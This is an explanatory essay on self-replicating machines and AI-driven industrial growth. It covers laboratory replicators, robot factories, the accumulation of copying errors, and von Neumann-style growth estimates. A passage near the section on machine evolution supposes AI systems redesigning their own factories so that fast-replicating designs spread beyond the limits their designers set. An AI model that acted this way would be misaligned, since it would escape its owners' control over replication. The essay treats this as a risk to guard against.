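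Most laboratory demonstrations of self-replication avoid the problem of vitamin parts by giving the machine finished parts for its copy. This is phase A of NASA's four-phase scale, in which a machine only has to assemble the parts it is given.

*Realization*, the part of NASA's study that proposes first experiments, sets out a plan for the Fertility Test, in which one robot builds a second and the second builds a third. The robots would work from a store of subassemblies, such as circuit cards and arm sections. Each would pass its software to the next on a floppy disk, so that onlookers would see a parent and its offspring rather than a single growing system of linked computers.

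The team expected this to take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars. Engineers would have to redesign ordinary robot arms so that similar arms could assemble them.

Penrose's blocks, from the 1950s, needed no computer. He put specially shaped blocks in a track and shook it from side to side. Loose blocks stayed separate until he added a pair that was already hooked together, which tilted its neighbours so that they hooked together in the same way. If he started with a pair linked in the opposite arrangement, the neighbours copied that arrangement instead. The experiment showed that a very simple mechanism can pass on a pattern, but Penrose had to make the blocks and supply the energy by shaking the track.

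Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a more capable machine in 2005 from cubes called Molecubes. Each cube contains a motor and a microprocessor, and is cut diagonally into two halves that can rotate against each other. Electromagnets on the faces let cubes attach and release. A stack of four cubes copied itself in about two and a half minutes by bending over, picking up new cubes and piling them next to itself. It couldn't reach over a finished stack of its own height, so the new stack helped complete itself.

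The robot did physically replicate itself, but the researchers placed the new cubes within its reach, and each cube already held a copy of the program. The robot therefore did not have to make a motor, wire a circuit or copy its instructions. The experiment is much closer to NASA's example of a row of robots that each lack one fuse than to a factory that starts with metal.

Later projects have tried to use simpler parts or more flexible designs. Matthew Moses, Gregory Chirikjian and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University built a constructor from 18 types of part, and it could assemble some of its own subsystems. This is harder than stacking identical cubes, but the parts still included conventional motors and processors. The machine also did not reach phase A, because it did not assemble a complete copy of itself.

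In 2022, Amira Abdel-Rahman, Neil Gershenfeld and colleagues at MIT described small robots that build structures from lattice blocks. The robots are made of similar blocks joined end to end, and they crawl over the structure like inchworms, carrying one block at a time. The blocks transmit power and data, so a structure can become a working machine without separate wiring. In principle the robots could build more robots, or larger ones that handle larger pieces. The researchers said a fully autonomous version was still years away, partly because the connectors needed to be stronger.

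Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where in 2025 he, Philippe Wyder and colleagues built robots that grow by absorbing modules. The modules are motorised bars that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at their ends. Several bars can join into a flat shape and then fold into a pyramid. In one experiment, a pyramid picked up another bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill.

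Freitas and Zachary distinguish growth, in which a machine adds to its own mass, from replication, in which it makes a complete copy. The Columbia experiments mainly show growth and self-repair. They could help keep robots running, since a machine that can take parts from broken machines needs fewer imports. But reusing a motor does not increase the total number of motors, so it can't support exponential growth for long.

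Researchers have shown that machines can assemble copies of themselves from parts that suit the machine, but not yet that machines can make the difficult parts. RepRap, by contrast, makes many of its own parts but relies on people to assemble them. Combining the two abilities would be a useful next step, though the motors and chips would still have to be imported.

### Factories where robots help to build robots

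The idea of robots building robots is much older than today's humanoid robots. A Japanese government study in the 1970s described a factory that ten people could run instead of about 750, and listed "self-reproduction" among its goals. Fujitsu Fanuc announced its robot-making plant in 1980.

A recent example is the plant that China's UBTECH opened in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), it can make 10,000 industrial humanoid robots a year, or one every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or a little over 200 eight-hour shifts, so the annual figure is plausible for a plant that works one shift a day.

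This figure is the plant's capacity, not its output. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, so the plant could make them more than five times as fast as the company was selling them. Most of the 16,123 humanoids it sold in those six months were smaller models.

The humanoids at the plant mostly move things, although UBTECH describes the plant as "robots building robots". They unload and stack pallets, load machines and carry materials alongside human workers. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026), an article for the Chinese government portal China.org.cn, lists different equipment for final assembly: robot arms that can work safely next to people, driverless carts, rotating workbenches and power-assisted manipulators. These manipulators usually take the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into place.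 Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of tests and an inspection in a lighting tunnel.

Software does more of the management at UBTECH's humanoid robot factory. UBTECH and the German company Siemens built a digital model of the plant to test its layout before production began. They also developed a system that schedules work, sends materials to workstations and records which parts go into each robot. This helps with information closure, since people no longer have to plan every step. But *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) says that the robots "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage in the current phase, which is more modest than the slogan.

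The humanoids may take over more of the assembly as they improve. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that UBTECH wants its Walker robots to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027. To do so, the company will have to improve the robots' dexterity, motion control and hands. These matter more in assembly than in carrying boxes, because a worker may have to thread a cable through a narrow joint or notice that a connector is slightly out of place.

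Even if robots did all the assembly, the plant would still depend on parts from elsewhere. The steps UBTECH describes are receiving, storing and moving materials, then assembling and testing robots. They don't include making chips, refining metals for magnets or grinding bearings, so the plant belongs near the bottom of NASA's ladder. It resembles phase A with human help, but on an industrial scale, unlike the laboratory machines. If deliveries of a single essential component stopped, the plant could build robots only until its stock of that component ran out.

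Human labour is another import, although the Tukey ratio excludes it because it adds no mass to the finished product. It is hard to remove even from highly automated production. In *It's time for a self reproducing machine*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a former employee describes a manufacturer that had tried for more than ten years to automate its production fully. Robots loaded the machine tools, cleaned the parts and measured them, and the system could often run unattended for six hours or more, but some of the robotic cells still needed frequent attention.

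The arithmetic of vitamin parts also applies to labour. If robots do a quarter of the work of building a robot, a fixed number of people can raise output by a third. If robots do 90% of it, the same people can raise output tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. After that, making more robots does not raise output unless they can do some of the remaining human work or the company hires more people. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 Fanuc planned to do both, increasing yearly output from about $70 million to $300 million in five years while its workforce grew from 100 to 200.

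## Copying accuracy and the accumulation of errors

A factory that can make all its own parts may still make some of them badly. Its copy then starts with slightly worse machines, which may make even worse ones. "Fidelity" is how closely a copy matches the design. A line of replicators can continue only if each copy is good enough to make another that works.

*RepRap*, the 3D printing project's own account of its work by Jones, Haufe and colleagues, uses "replication" for a copy that falls within specified tolerances and works as well as the original, even if it isn't perfect. It uses "reproduction" for any approximate copy, which is what living things make.

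Errors can occur in the stored instructions or in the physical parts and tools. Error-correcting codes can make errors in the instructions very rare, but they cannot correct a badly made part.

### Errors in the instructions

Digital instructions are easy to keep accurate, because each bit can only be 0 or 1 and a corrected bit is as good as the original. The simplest method is to store three copies and take the majority value of each bit. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at a particular bit, and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion. With five copies, the error rate is about 300,000 times lower.

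In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben recommend error-correcting codes, which add check symbols to each block of data. One code used on spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in each block. It takes about 14% more memory than the data alone, while storing three copies takes 200% more.

According to Ellery and Eiben, space systems routinely achieve one error per billion bits, and replicators should aim for one per million billion. NASA's lunar factory needed about 272 billion bits of instructions. Each copy would contain about 272 wrong bits at the routine rate, while only about one copy in 3,700 would contain any at the target rate. If each factory also repairs its instructions before passing them on, errors are unlikely to build up.

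The harm an error does depends on where it falls and what kind it is. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) describes a simulated set of small machines that sort blocks, copy a tape and build from it. Changing a single bit on the tape should usually do little, because most blocks are passive filler. Adding or deleting a bit is much worse, because it shifts every later bit, so the machines misread the rest of the tape.

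### Errors in the parts

A factory with a perfect drawing of a shaft can still cut the shaft badly on a worn lathe, because a machine tool tends to transfer the shape of its own guides to whatever it cuts. If the slide of a grinding machine sags by 0.02 mm in the middle, the surfaces it grinds will be slightly curved. One of those surfaces may be the slide of the next grinding machine, which will then have that curve as well as new errors of its own.

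Physical patterns can pass on errors too. In NASA's lunar design, the casting robot uses a library of about 1,000 sample parts to shape plaster moulds. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* gives the accuracy of such castings as about 0.1 mm for small parts. Metal also shrinks as it cools. If each factory cast its library from its parent's, and every casting came out 1% smaller than its pattern, the patterns would be almost 10% too small after ten generations.

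The robot could avoid this by carving the mould to dimensions stored in its instructions, which the NASA design also allows. The parent's shrinkage would then not carry over. However, the part's accuracy would depend on how well the robot could measure, so the robot would need a reliable standard of length.

### Kowald's model

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), Axel Kowald, who studies ageing at Newcastle University, argues that errors in parts could eventually stop a line of self-replicating spacecraft. He wanted to explain why we have found no alien probes in the solar system, and he started from a problem in cell biology. Ribosomes consist partly of proteins that other ribosomes built, so an inaccurate ribosome may build even less accurate ones.

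Biologists who modelled this in the 1970s found that below a critical accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. They called this an "error catastrophe". Above that accuracy, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a stable level.

A much simpler equation than theirs shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose each generation of machine tools adds a new error a and passes on a fraction b of the error it inherited:

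e(n + 1) = a + b × e(n)

If a is 0.01 mm and b is 0.5, the error levels off at a / (1 − b), or 0.02 mm. If b is 1, it grows by 0.01 mm every generation without limit. If b is 1.2, it reaches about 1.9 mm after 20 generations. A line of machines can therefore keep working despite imperfect manufacturing if each generation removes enough of the error it inherits.

Kowald's model of probes leaves out this kind of correction. It assumes that a probe's functional status, S, falls by the same proportion in every generation, n, and that a less functional probe takes longer to copy itself:

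S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here q is a quality factor below 1, T is the replication time, k sets the overall speed, and S_d is the level at which replication stops. Kowald sets q at 0.95, S_d at 0.1 and k at 425, so that the first replication takes 500 years.

| Generation | Functional status | Replication time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,600 |
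| 30 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |

The line of probes ends after about 45 generations, so if the stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years. Travelling at 1% of the speed of light, they cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000.

Kowald calls this a toy model and accepts that it predicts failure for every q below 1. He also accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, but argues that they would have no reason to. Better quality control takes time and equipment, and builders with limited lifespans would rather have results soon than send working probes to stars they will never hear from.

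This argument is weaker for factories. If every factory builds two copies, there will be about a million factories in the 20th generation and 35 trillion in the 45th. A limit of 45 generations would do little to contain them, because they would probably run out of materials or space first.

If the first replication took one year instead of 500, the slowdown from copying errors would matter sooner, but it would also give the owner a reason to improve accuracy. With Kowald's other numbers, 20 generations would take about 38 years. If inspection prevented the slowdown but made every replication 10% longer, they would take 22 years, and the inspected line would be ahead from the fifth generation. Even if inspection made every replication 50% longer, 20 generations would take only 30 years. Kowald's reasoning could still apply to an owner who wanted just three or four generations.

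### How many defects a line can survive

A separate calculation shows how accurate manufacturing must be if nobody inspects or repairs anything. Suppose a factory has N parts, each with a chance p of a defect that stops the copy from working. The chance that a copy works is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. If the factory builds r copies, an average of at least one will work only if:

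p ≤ ln(r) / N

If a factory of a million parts builds two copies of itself, p must be below about 0.7 in a million. Building ten copies raises the limit only to 2.3 in a million. Ellery and Eiben give the same exponential formula for the chance of copying a genome without error.

Ordinary manufacturing is far less accurate than this. The NASA study mentions an automated machining system at Lockheed, around 1980, that made parts correctly five times out of six. But a factory can reject a bad part before it goes into the copy. The table shows what happens if one part in 10,000 has a fatal defect and each independent inspection misses 1% of the defects.

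| Inspections | Fatal defects per copy | Copies that work | Working copies per factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Practically none | 0 |
| One | 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.01 | 99% | 1.98 |

The line of copies dies out with one inspection but almost doubles every generation with two. Three such inspections would be enough even if one part in six were bad, because each copy would contain an average of about 0.2 fatal defects and 82% of the copies would work. The factory would have to make 20% more parts to replace the bad ones, but it could melt down and reuse many of the rejects.

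Copying could be less accurate still if the parent can repair its copy. The parent could switch on the copy, find the faulty part and replace it. If the average copy had one fatal defect, repair would take one extra part for every million in the machine, plus the time to find the fault. A defect would end the line only if the parent could not diagnose or fix it.

Copies also have to last long enough to replicate. A note on the website Dercuano points out that a population of machines shrinks if their average lifetime is shorter than the time they take to copy themselves. If they last eight times as long as replication takes, the population grows at about seven-eighths of the rate it would reach if they never failed. Making them last even longer adds little to growth, though it still saves materials.

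The table's weakest assumption is that the inspections are independent. Three inspections that use the same faulty gauge may all pass the same bad part. Inspection therefore protects a line of factories only if the measuring instruments stay accurate.

### Making tools more accurate than their parents

Engineers have long made tools that are more accurate than the machines used to produce them. The classic example is the surface plate, a very flat slab used as a reference for other measurements. The British engineer Joseph Whitworth popularised a way to make one in the 19th century, and Hackaday's *When Nearly Flat Isn’t Really Flat* (2023) credits the technique with giving later engineering its precision.

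The method uses three roughly flat plates. An engineer coats plate A with dye and rubs it against plate B. The dye marks the high spots, which the engineer scrapes away until the two plates match. The engineer does the same with B and C, then C and A, and repeats the cycle.

Two plates can match without being flat, because a dome fits into a hollow, but three plates can't all match this way. If A has a dome of height a, B must have a hollow of depth a to match it, and C must have a dome of height a to match B. A and C are then both domed and touch only in the middle, so all three pairs can match only if a is zero. Turning the plates between comparisons also removes twisted shapes that might otherwise fit together.

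The engineer doesn't need a flatter surface to start from, so the new plate need not inherit the errors of the machine that first cut it, and b in the equation above is close to zero. The engineer can finish the plate by lapping, which wears away the high spots with a fine abrasive. *Machinery's Handbook*, a standard engineering reference, says that a top-grade round plate 300 mm across must be flat to within 1.1 micrometres (about a thousandth of a millimetre). That is roughly 90 times finer than the casting accuracy in NASA's design.

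Even the best surface plate is not perfectly flat. *Data analysis for surface plate calibration*, a US government report, explains that engineers can measure how far a plate deviates from flatness and decide whether it is good enough for the job. A machine can also correct for its own errors once they have been measured.

RepRap Ltd's *Making RepRaps more accurate* proposes using software to correct a 3D printer's errors. The printer holds a ball bearing on its nozzle and touches an accurately made calibration object at many points. The differences between the points' true and measured positions give a map of the printer's errors, which the software uses to adjust every movement. This would work for an inaccurate printer as long as its errors are repeatable. RepRap Ltd had demonstrated the probing but had not yet built the full correction system. The accuracy would also depend on the ball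 and the calibration object, which a self-replicating system would have to make or obtain.

Some direct evidence comes from machines that copy their own parts. The first RepRap printer built from another RepRap's printed parts was within tolerance of its parent and worked just as well. Jones and colleagues attribute this to the screws and other adjusters that let the owner make each new machine as accurate as the old one. They conclude that RepRap copying is "not subject to degeneracy".

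One successful copy is weak evidence for such a general claim. The new printer's bought parts came from factories with their own accurate tools, which would have prevented many errors from accumulating, and a person made the adjustments. A factory with higher closure would lack some of that help.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes eliminate the error catastrophe and that precise measurement and calibration may keep the manufacturing accurate. Error-correcting codes do not address Kowald's argument, which is about errors that occur "without a single bit being changed". Measurement and calibration do address it, but Ellery gives them one sentence and cites a popular history of precision engineering. That history shows that human industry has kept improving its tools, but nobody has yet shown that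 a compact, isolated factory could do the same.

### Which measuring instruments a factory would have to import

Some reference standards can be made almost anywhere. To make a flat reference surface, engineers need only three plates and a way to compare them. They can check a right angle by comparing squares with one another, and a set of angles by seeing whether they add up to a full circle.

Length is different because it needs an agreed unit. A factory that made everything itself could use the wrong unit without much trouble. If its millimetre were 1% too long, its shafts would still fit its own holes, but imported bearings would fit neither the shafts nor the holes. A factory that buys parts therefore has to match its suppliers' standards.

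It could do so with gauge blocks, which are hard blocks of accurately known thickness. These differ from most vitamin parts because one set can check many others. If a master set checked 100 working sets, and each of those checked 100 more, 10,000 factories would have gauges only two comparisons removed from the master. Gauge blocks are also small enough to stockpile, so cutting off the supply would take a long time to have much effect.

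Electronic instruments would be harder to replace. Seoul National University's lecture slides *Flatness Measurement* (2018) include coordinate measuring machines, which record the position of many points on an object's surface. These machines need sensors, precise scales and computers. Marinko's *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) counts sensors among the hardest things for a replicator to make. NASA's team noted that lasers can measure to one micrometre, but left open whether its factory could make such a laser.

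A factory would also need good thermometers, because a metre of steel grows by about 12 micrometres for each degree of warming, ten times the error allowed in the best 300 mm surface plate. The instruments need maintenance too. *Machinery's Handbook* warns that surface plates drift out of tolerance and that only trained technicians should restore them. The factory would also have to import this skill until robots could do the work.

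So a factory with no imports could make its own flat surfaces and squares, but probably not the instruments that make automated inspection fast. It might compensate by working more slowly or designing machines with looser tolerances.

### Whether errors would stop replication or help it escape

Copying errors are a problem for the replicator, and could also be one for its owner if a faulty copy still replicates but no longer stays within the limits its designers set. Most of the debate about this concerns interstellar probes, particularly whether some might mutate into "predators" that use other probes as raw material.

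Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, used equations that ecologists developed for animals to model such populations spreading between stars. In many cases both kinds of probe survived, often with large numbers of prey, so predators would not necessarily wipe out the original probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) adds that predators could not catch probes already moving outward at the same top speed, but this would not protect a factory that stays in one place.

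These models start with a working predator and do not show that a copying error could produce one. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers how this might happen. The danger is greater if the same system both recognises other probes and looks for resources, since one mutation could then affect both. A factory could have a similar weakness if its robots collected scrap and relied on tags to recognise working machines. A single fault in a robot's tag reader could then make it dismantle its neighbours, but the robot would pass on the fault only if it was also in the instructions for new robots.

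### Whether machines could evolve

Copying errors can drive evolution only if copies inherit them and some of the errors help the machines that carry them replicate. Copies easily inherit errors in instructions, but they usually do not inherit a defect in a part, such as a bent shaft, unless the factory uses that shaft as a pattern or as part of a tool that makes more shafts. Most errors in parts will therefore make individual machines worse without creating a new design.

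Even inherited errors would mostly be harmful. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* summarises a paper in which the engineer Eric Drexler argues that a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates small, uncoordinated changes to its structure. Machines generally don't, because a thicker shaft no longer fits its bearing, and a larger bearing no longer fits its housing. A useful change may require all three to change together. Freitas and Merkle consider this fragility desirable and suggest that designers ensure small changes produce machines that cannot replicate.

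Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) notes that cells tolerate enormous error and discard most of their offspring, while selection keeps the ones that work. A factory that needs a year and 100 tons of material for each copy could tolerate far fewer failures. It would also produce far fewer variants than bacteria, since one flask can hold a hundred billion cells.

But a fragile machine can have instructions that are easy to change. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* replies to Drexler that evolution acts on the genome, so whether a machine can evolve depends on whether small changes to its instructions lead to other workable designs. Ellery and Eiben similarly distinguish instructions that describe each part directly, which tend to be brittle, from instructions that describe a process of growth, which tolerate more mutations. Ellery and Eiben suggest that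 designers might be able to choose a form of instructions in which every mutation stops replication.

Simple numbers in the instructions would be a weak point. Suppose a factory's program stops replication after 20 generations and stores that limit as a five-bit number. Changing one bit turns 20 into 21, 22, 28, 16 or 4. Three of these five errors raise the limit without affecting any machinery. A line that reached 28 generations instead of 20 could have 256 times as many factories in its last generation, so selection would favour it.

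Error correction makes this mutation very unlikely. At one error per billion bits, the chance that a higher limit appears in any of a million copies is about 0.3%. At one error per million billion bits, the chance is about three in a billion. Ellery and Eiben conclude that error correction either halts evolution or only slows it, depending on how one interprets the remaining errors. At these error rates, the difference would matter only for extremely large populations.

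Deliberate changes are a more likely source of new designs. RepRap has already changed this way because users modify their printers and share the improvements. Some, for example, replaced the original temperature sensor with a different type. Jones and colleagues compare the process to breeding Labradors from wolves.

An AI that redesigned its own factory could do this much faster, which would make random mutation largely irrelevant. It could change the shaft, bearing and housing together, test the result in simulation and build a prototype, so the fragility that blocks random mutation would be much less of an obstacle. Error-correcting codes would preserve a dangerous new design as faithfully as a safe one.

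Selection might still matter if many AI systems redesigned their factories independently, because the designs that replicated fastest would tend to become the most common, even if no one had chosen them for their speed. Preventing this would require controlling who can change the instructions, as well as copying them accurately.

Ellery and Eiben would also stop replicators from learning, by fixing the connection strengths in the neural networks that control them. But they acknowledge that no two manufactured circuits are exactly alike, so each network needs some adjustment to work properly. Designers would have to allow that adjustment without letting the machine learn new behaviour.

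## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself

If every factory builds one copy of itself a year, one factory becomes 2ⁿ factories after n years, or about a thousand after ten years and a million after twenty. Starting with 16 factories instead of one saves only four years, so the doubling time soon matters much more than the initial number of factories.

This exponential growth can't continue forever. Freitas and Merkle point out that it requires abundant materials and energy, somewhere to put waste, machines that survive long enough to replicate, and room for the copies.

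### When factories run out of room

Suppose identical square factories are laid out like floor tiles, and each can build a copy only on an empty square next to it. A factory with neighbours on all four sides has to stop replicating. Soon only the factories at the edge can build copies, and the edge grows more slowly than the area. A block with 100 times the area has an edge only ten times as long.

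Freitas and Merkle report that the number of factories in one such layout grows as 2n² − 6n + 8, where n is the number of rounds of copying. The table compares this with unlimited doubling.

| Rounds | Unlimited doubling | Square factories side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 688 |

Growth is exponential for four rounds and quadratic after that. The slowdown would be a serious problem for a lunar factory that could only expand outward from one site. It matters much less if trucks and ships can carry the copies elsewhere, or if the owner starts at many distant sites. NASA's lunar seed was a disc 120 metres across, and such discs would need almost 34 doublings to cover all the land on Earth.

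Ecologists often model growth toward a limit with the logistic equation, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of available room or resources already in use. A population using half of what is available grows at half its original rate. Plotted over time, population size follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first.

### Input-output analysis

A factory can double every year only if its suppliers, and their suppliers, do too. Economists use input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, to find out how fast a whole chain of industries can expand. A statistical agency asks businesses what they buy and from which industries, then adds up the answers in a table. One column might list the ore, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945, Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States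 would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

An economy with two industries is enough to show how a growth rate comes out of such a table. Suppose that:

- steel mills need 0.5 tons of machines for each ton of steel they make per year;
- machine works need 0.75 tons of machines for each ton of machines they make per year, and use up one ton of steel in the process;
- a tenth of all machines wear out every year.

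Making one ton of machines a year therefore takes 1.25 tons of existing machines, 0.75 in the machine works and 0.5 in the mill that supplies the steel. If the economy has 125 tons of machines, it can make 100 tons a year. It needs 12.5 tons to replace the ones that wear out, which leaves 87.5 tons for growth. The growth rate, g, is 87.5 / 125, or 0.7 a year:

g = 1 / (0.5 + 0.75) − 0.1 = 0.7

Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by a rate like this gives the doubling time. This economy doubles in about a year, rather than growing by 70%, because new machines start making more machines before the year ends.

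This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate it can sustain if it reinvests everything it makes. Von Neumann showed how to find this rate for any number of industries. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the problem as finding the largest factor such that the economy can make at least that many times as much of every good as it uses. If that factor is below one, the economy shrinks however its owners arrange it. Ellery's vertical closure condition is meant to rule this out.

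With hundreds of industries, the calculation uses the same reasoning in matrix form:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry, Ax is what the industries use up, Dx is the replacement for worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Only one value of g gives every industry a positive output, and the same calculation gives the mix of industries that can sustain that growth rate.

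The economy reaches this rate only with the right mix of machines. In the example, 40% of them must be in steel mills. If 80% are there instead, the machine works can make only 33 tons of machines a year, and growth starts at 17%. The owners could fix this by sending every new machine to the machine works. They would reach the right mix after about 1.3 years, but would then be roughly half a year behind owners who had started with it.

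According to the turnpike theorem, even owners who ultimately want other goods, such as houses, usually do best over the long term by reaching the fastest-growing mix of products early, keeping to it for most of the period and switching to the goods they want near the end. This is similar to how a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach a motorway.

### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of online articles. He used government tables for 2017 that divide the economy into 398 sectors, and data on each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out.

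Binder's growth rates and the other estimates of rapid growth discussed below assume that AI can do all human work, or at least all of it in mining, manufacturing, construction and power. AI can't do this yet, and Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that current systems are not close to it.

The assumption matters because a shortage of workers keeps today's economy from growing this way. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. Doubling the number of factories would achieve little without more workers to staff them. If investment could also produce workers, that limit would disappear. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reaches a similar conclusion with a much simpler model, in which growth becomes explosive because the stock of AI workers can expand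 quickly.

Binder keeps technology fixed and replaces each worker with equipment. A robot body costs $30,000, about the price of a car, and works almost around the clock. At $30 an hour, its labour is worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, where a $425,000 server replaces about 130 workers.

The table shows Binder's annual growth rates, which depend heavily on how many hours the plants run. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. "Non-stop" means running without any stops. Each row adds one obstacle to the row above it.

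| | Current operation | Full capacity in current shifts | Emergency | Non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers at central cost | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice as much equipment | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

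Under the central cost estimates for robots and computers, the economy doubles in about six and a half months to 1.2 years. In the slowest case in the table, doubling takes three years.

The cost of replacing workers makes little difference. Robot manufacturing and data centres account for only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy, against 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the central rates fall to between 0.33 and 0.69. The computing estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of ten, because it relies on a figure for the human brain's processing power whose plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. In a forum reply, Binder (posting as djbinder) accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher would be a strong drag on growth, but expects them to fall quickly.

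Construction delays slow growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and machines that could have been making more machines. If all new equipment took half a year to come into use, an economy that could otherwise grow at 0.8 a year would grow at only about 0.59. With a two-year delay, growth would be 0.38, and making every machine twice as productive would raise it to only 0.54. Delays therefore matter more as everything else gets faster. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. He notes that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.

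**Depletion and electrification.** Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would require mining about as much again, from poorer ore. But Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy. Fossil fuels are a bigger problem, and energy is probably the tightest physical bottleneck. Oil would run short by the time the economy had grown fourfold. If the economy ran entirely on electricity, at the costs expected for 2030, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and batteries.

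These last figures are well below the 0.70 in the table, which is supposed to allow for replacing fossil fuels. If construction lags slow the electric economy by the same proportion as they slow the economy in the table, it would double in about 1.6 to 1.8 years, before accounting for any consumption. The solar figure may also be too high because it assumes four hours of battery storage, which a reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* called "not nearly enough" for a reliable supply.

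**Consumption.** The bottom row of the table uses a standard economic model of how people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. Nobody knows whether the model would apply to an economy that doubled every year or two. Competition between countries could push investment up. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

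The results don't depend much on American data. With coarser tables and free labour, Binder gets rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, excluding two countries with unreliable data. The rate for the United States on the same basis is 0.54.

Binder has since allowed production methods to differ from those of 2017, but without assuming new inventions. A fully automated company doesn't need offices, payroll staff or driver's cabs. It could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years makes little sense when the economy doubles every year. Some older methods would become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers but less machinery than a modern one, and robots would make the extra labour cheap. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Several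 of these adjustments are rough guesses, and Binder has not recalculated the effect of depletion for the new methods.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure by simpler methods in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, which describes it as a rough note. They expect growth to begin before robots can replace manual workers. AI would observe workers through cameras and microphones, advise each of them and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a twofold gain from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and another twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs, or roughly tenfold in total.

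The threefold gain from better-run firms seems too high, because it assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best. Binder attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between plants to things AI could fix, such as management, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement error.

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long industry would take to double once robots can do the manual work. One compares the value factories add each year with the value of their equipment and buildings. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so they would need about two years to add as much value as those assets are worth. Round-the-clock operation would roughly cancel out the cost of robot labour, and better management by AI might make the process two to four times faster. That gives a doubling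 time of about a year or less.

The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A robot that works day and night as well as the best human workers might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and rapid growth would require many new factories at once. Counting the cost of those factories raises the estimate to between one and two years. Not having to pay human engineers and managers might halve it.

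Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the robot calculation. They summarise both results as about one year but conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". They also note that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while products in high demand, such as solar panels and electric cars, have doubled about every two years.

The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it looks. It is not an independent check, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory calculation. That calculation also covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out power stations, which need a lot of equipment for what they produce.

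### Whether doubling times would shorten

Davidson and Hadshar argue that growth would then speed up, because products usually get cheaper to make as an industry produces more of them. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. Halving costs takes between 1 and 10 doublings for chemicals and about 0.2 for computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of robots to halve with every one to five doublings.

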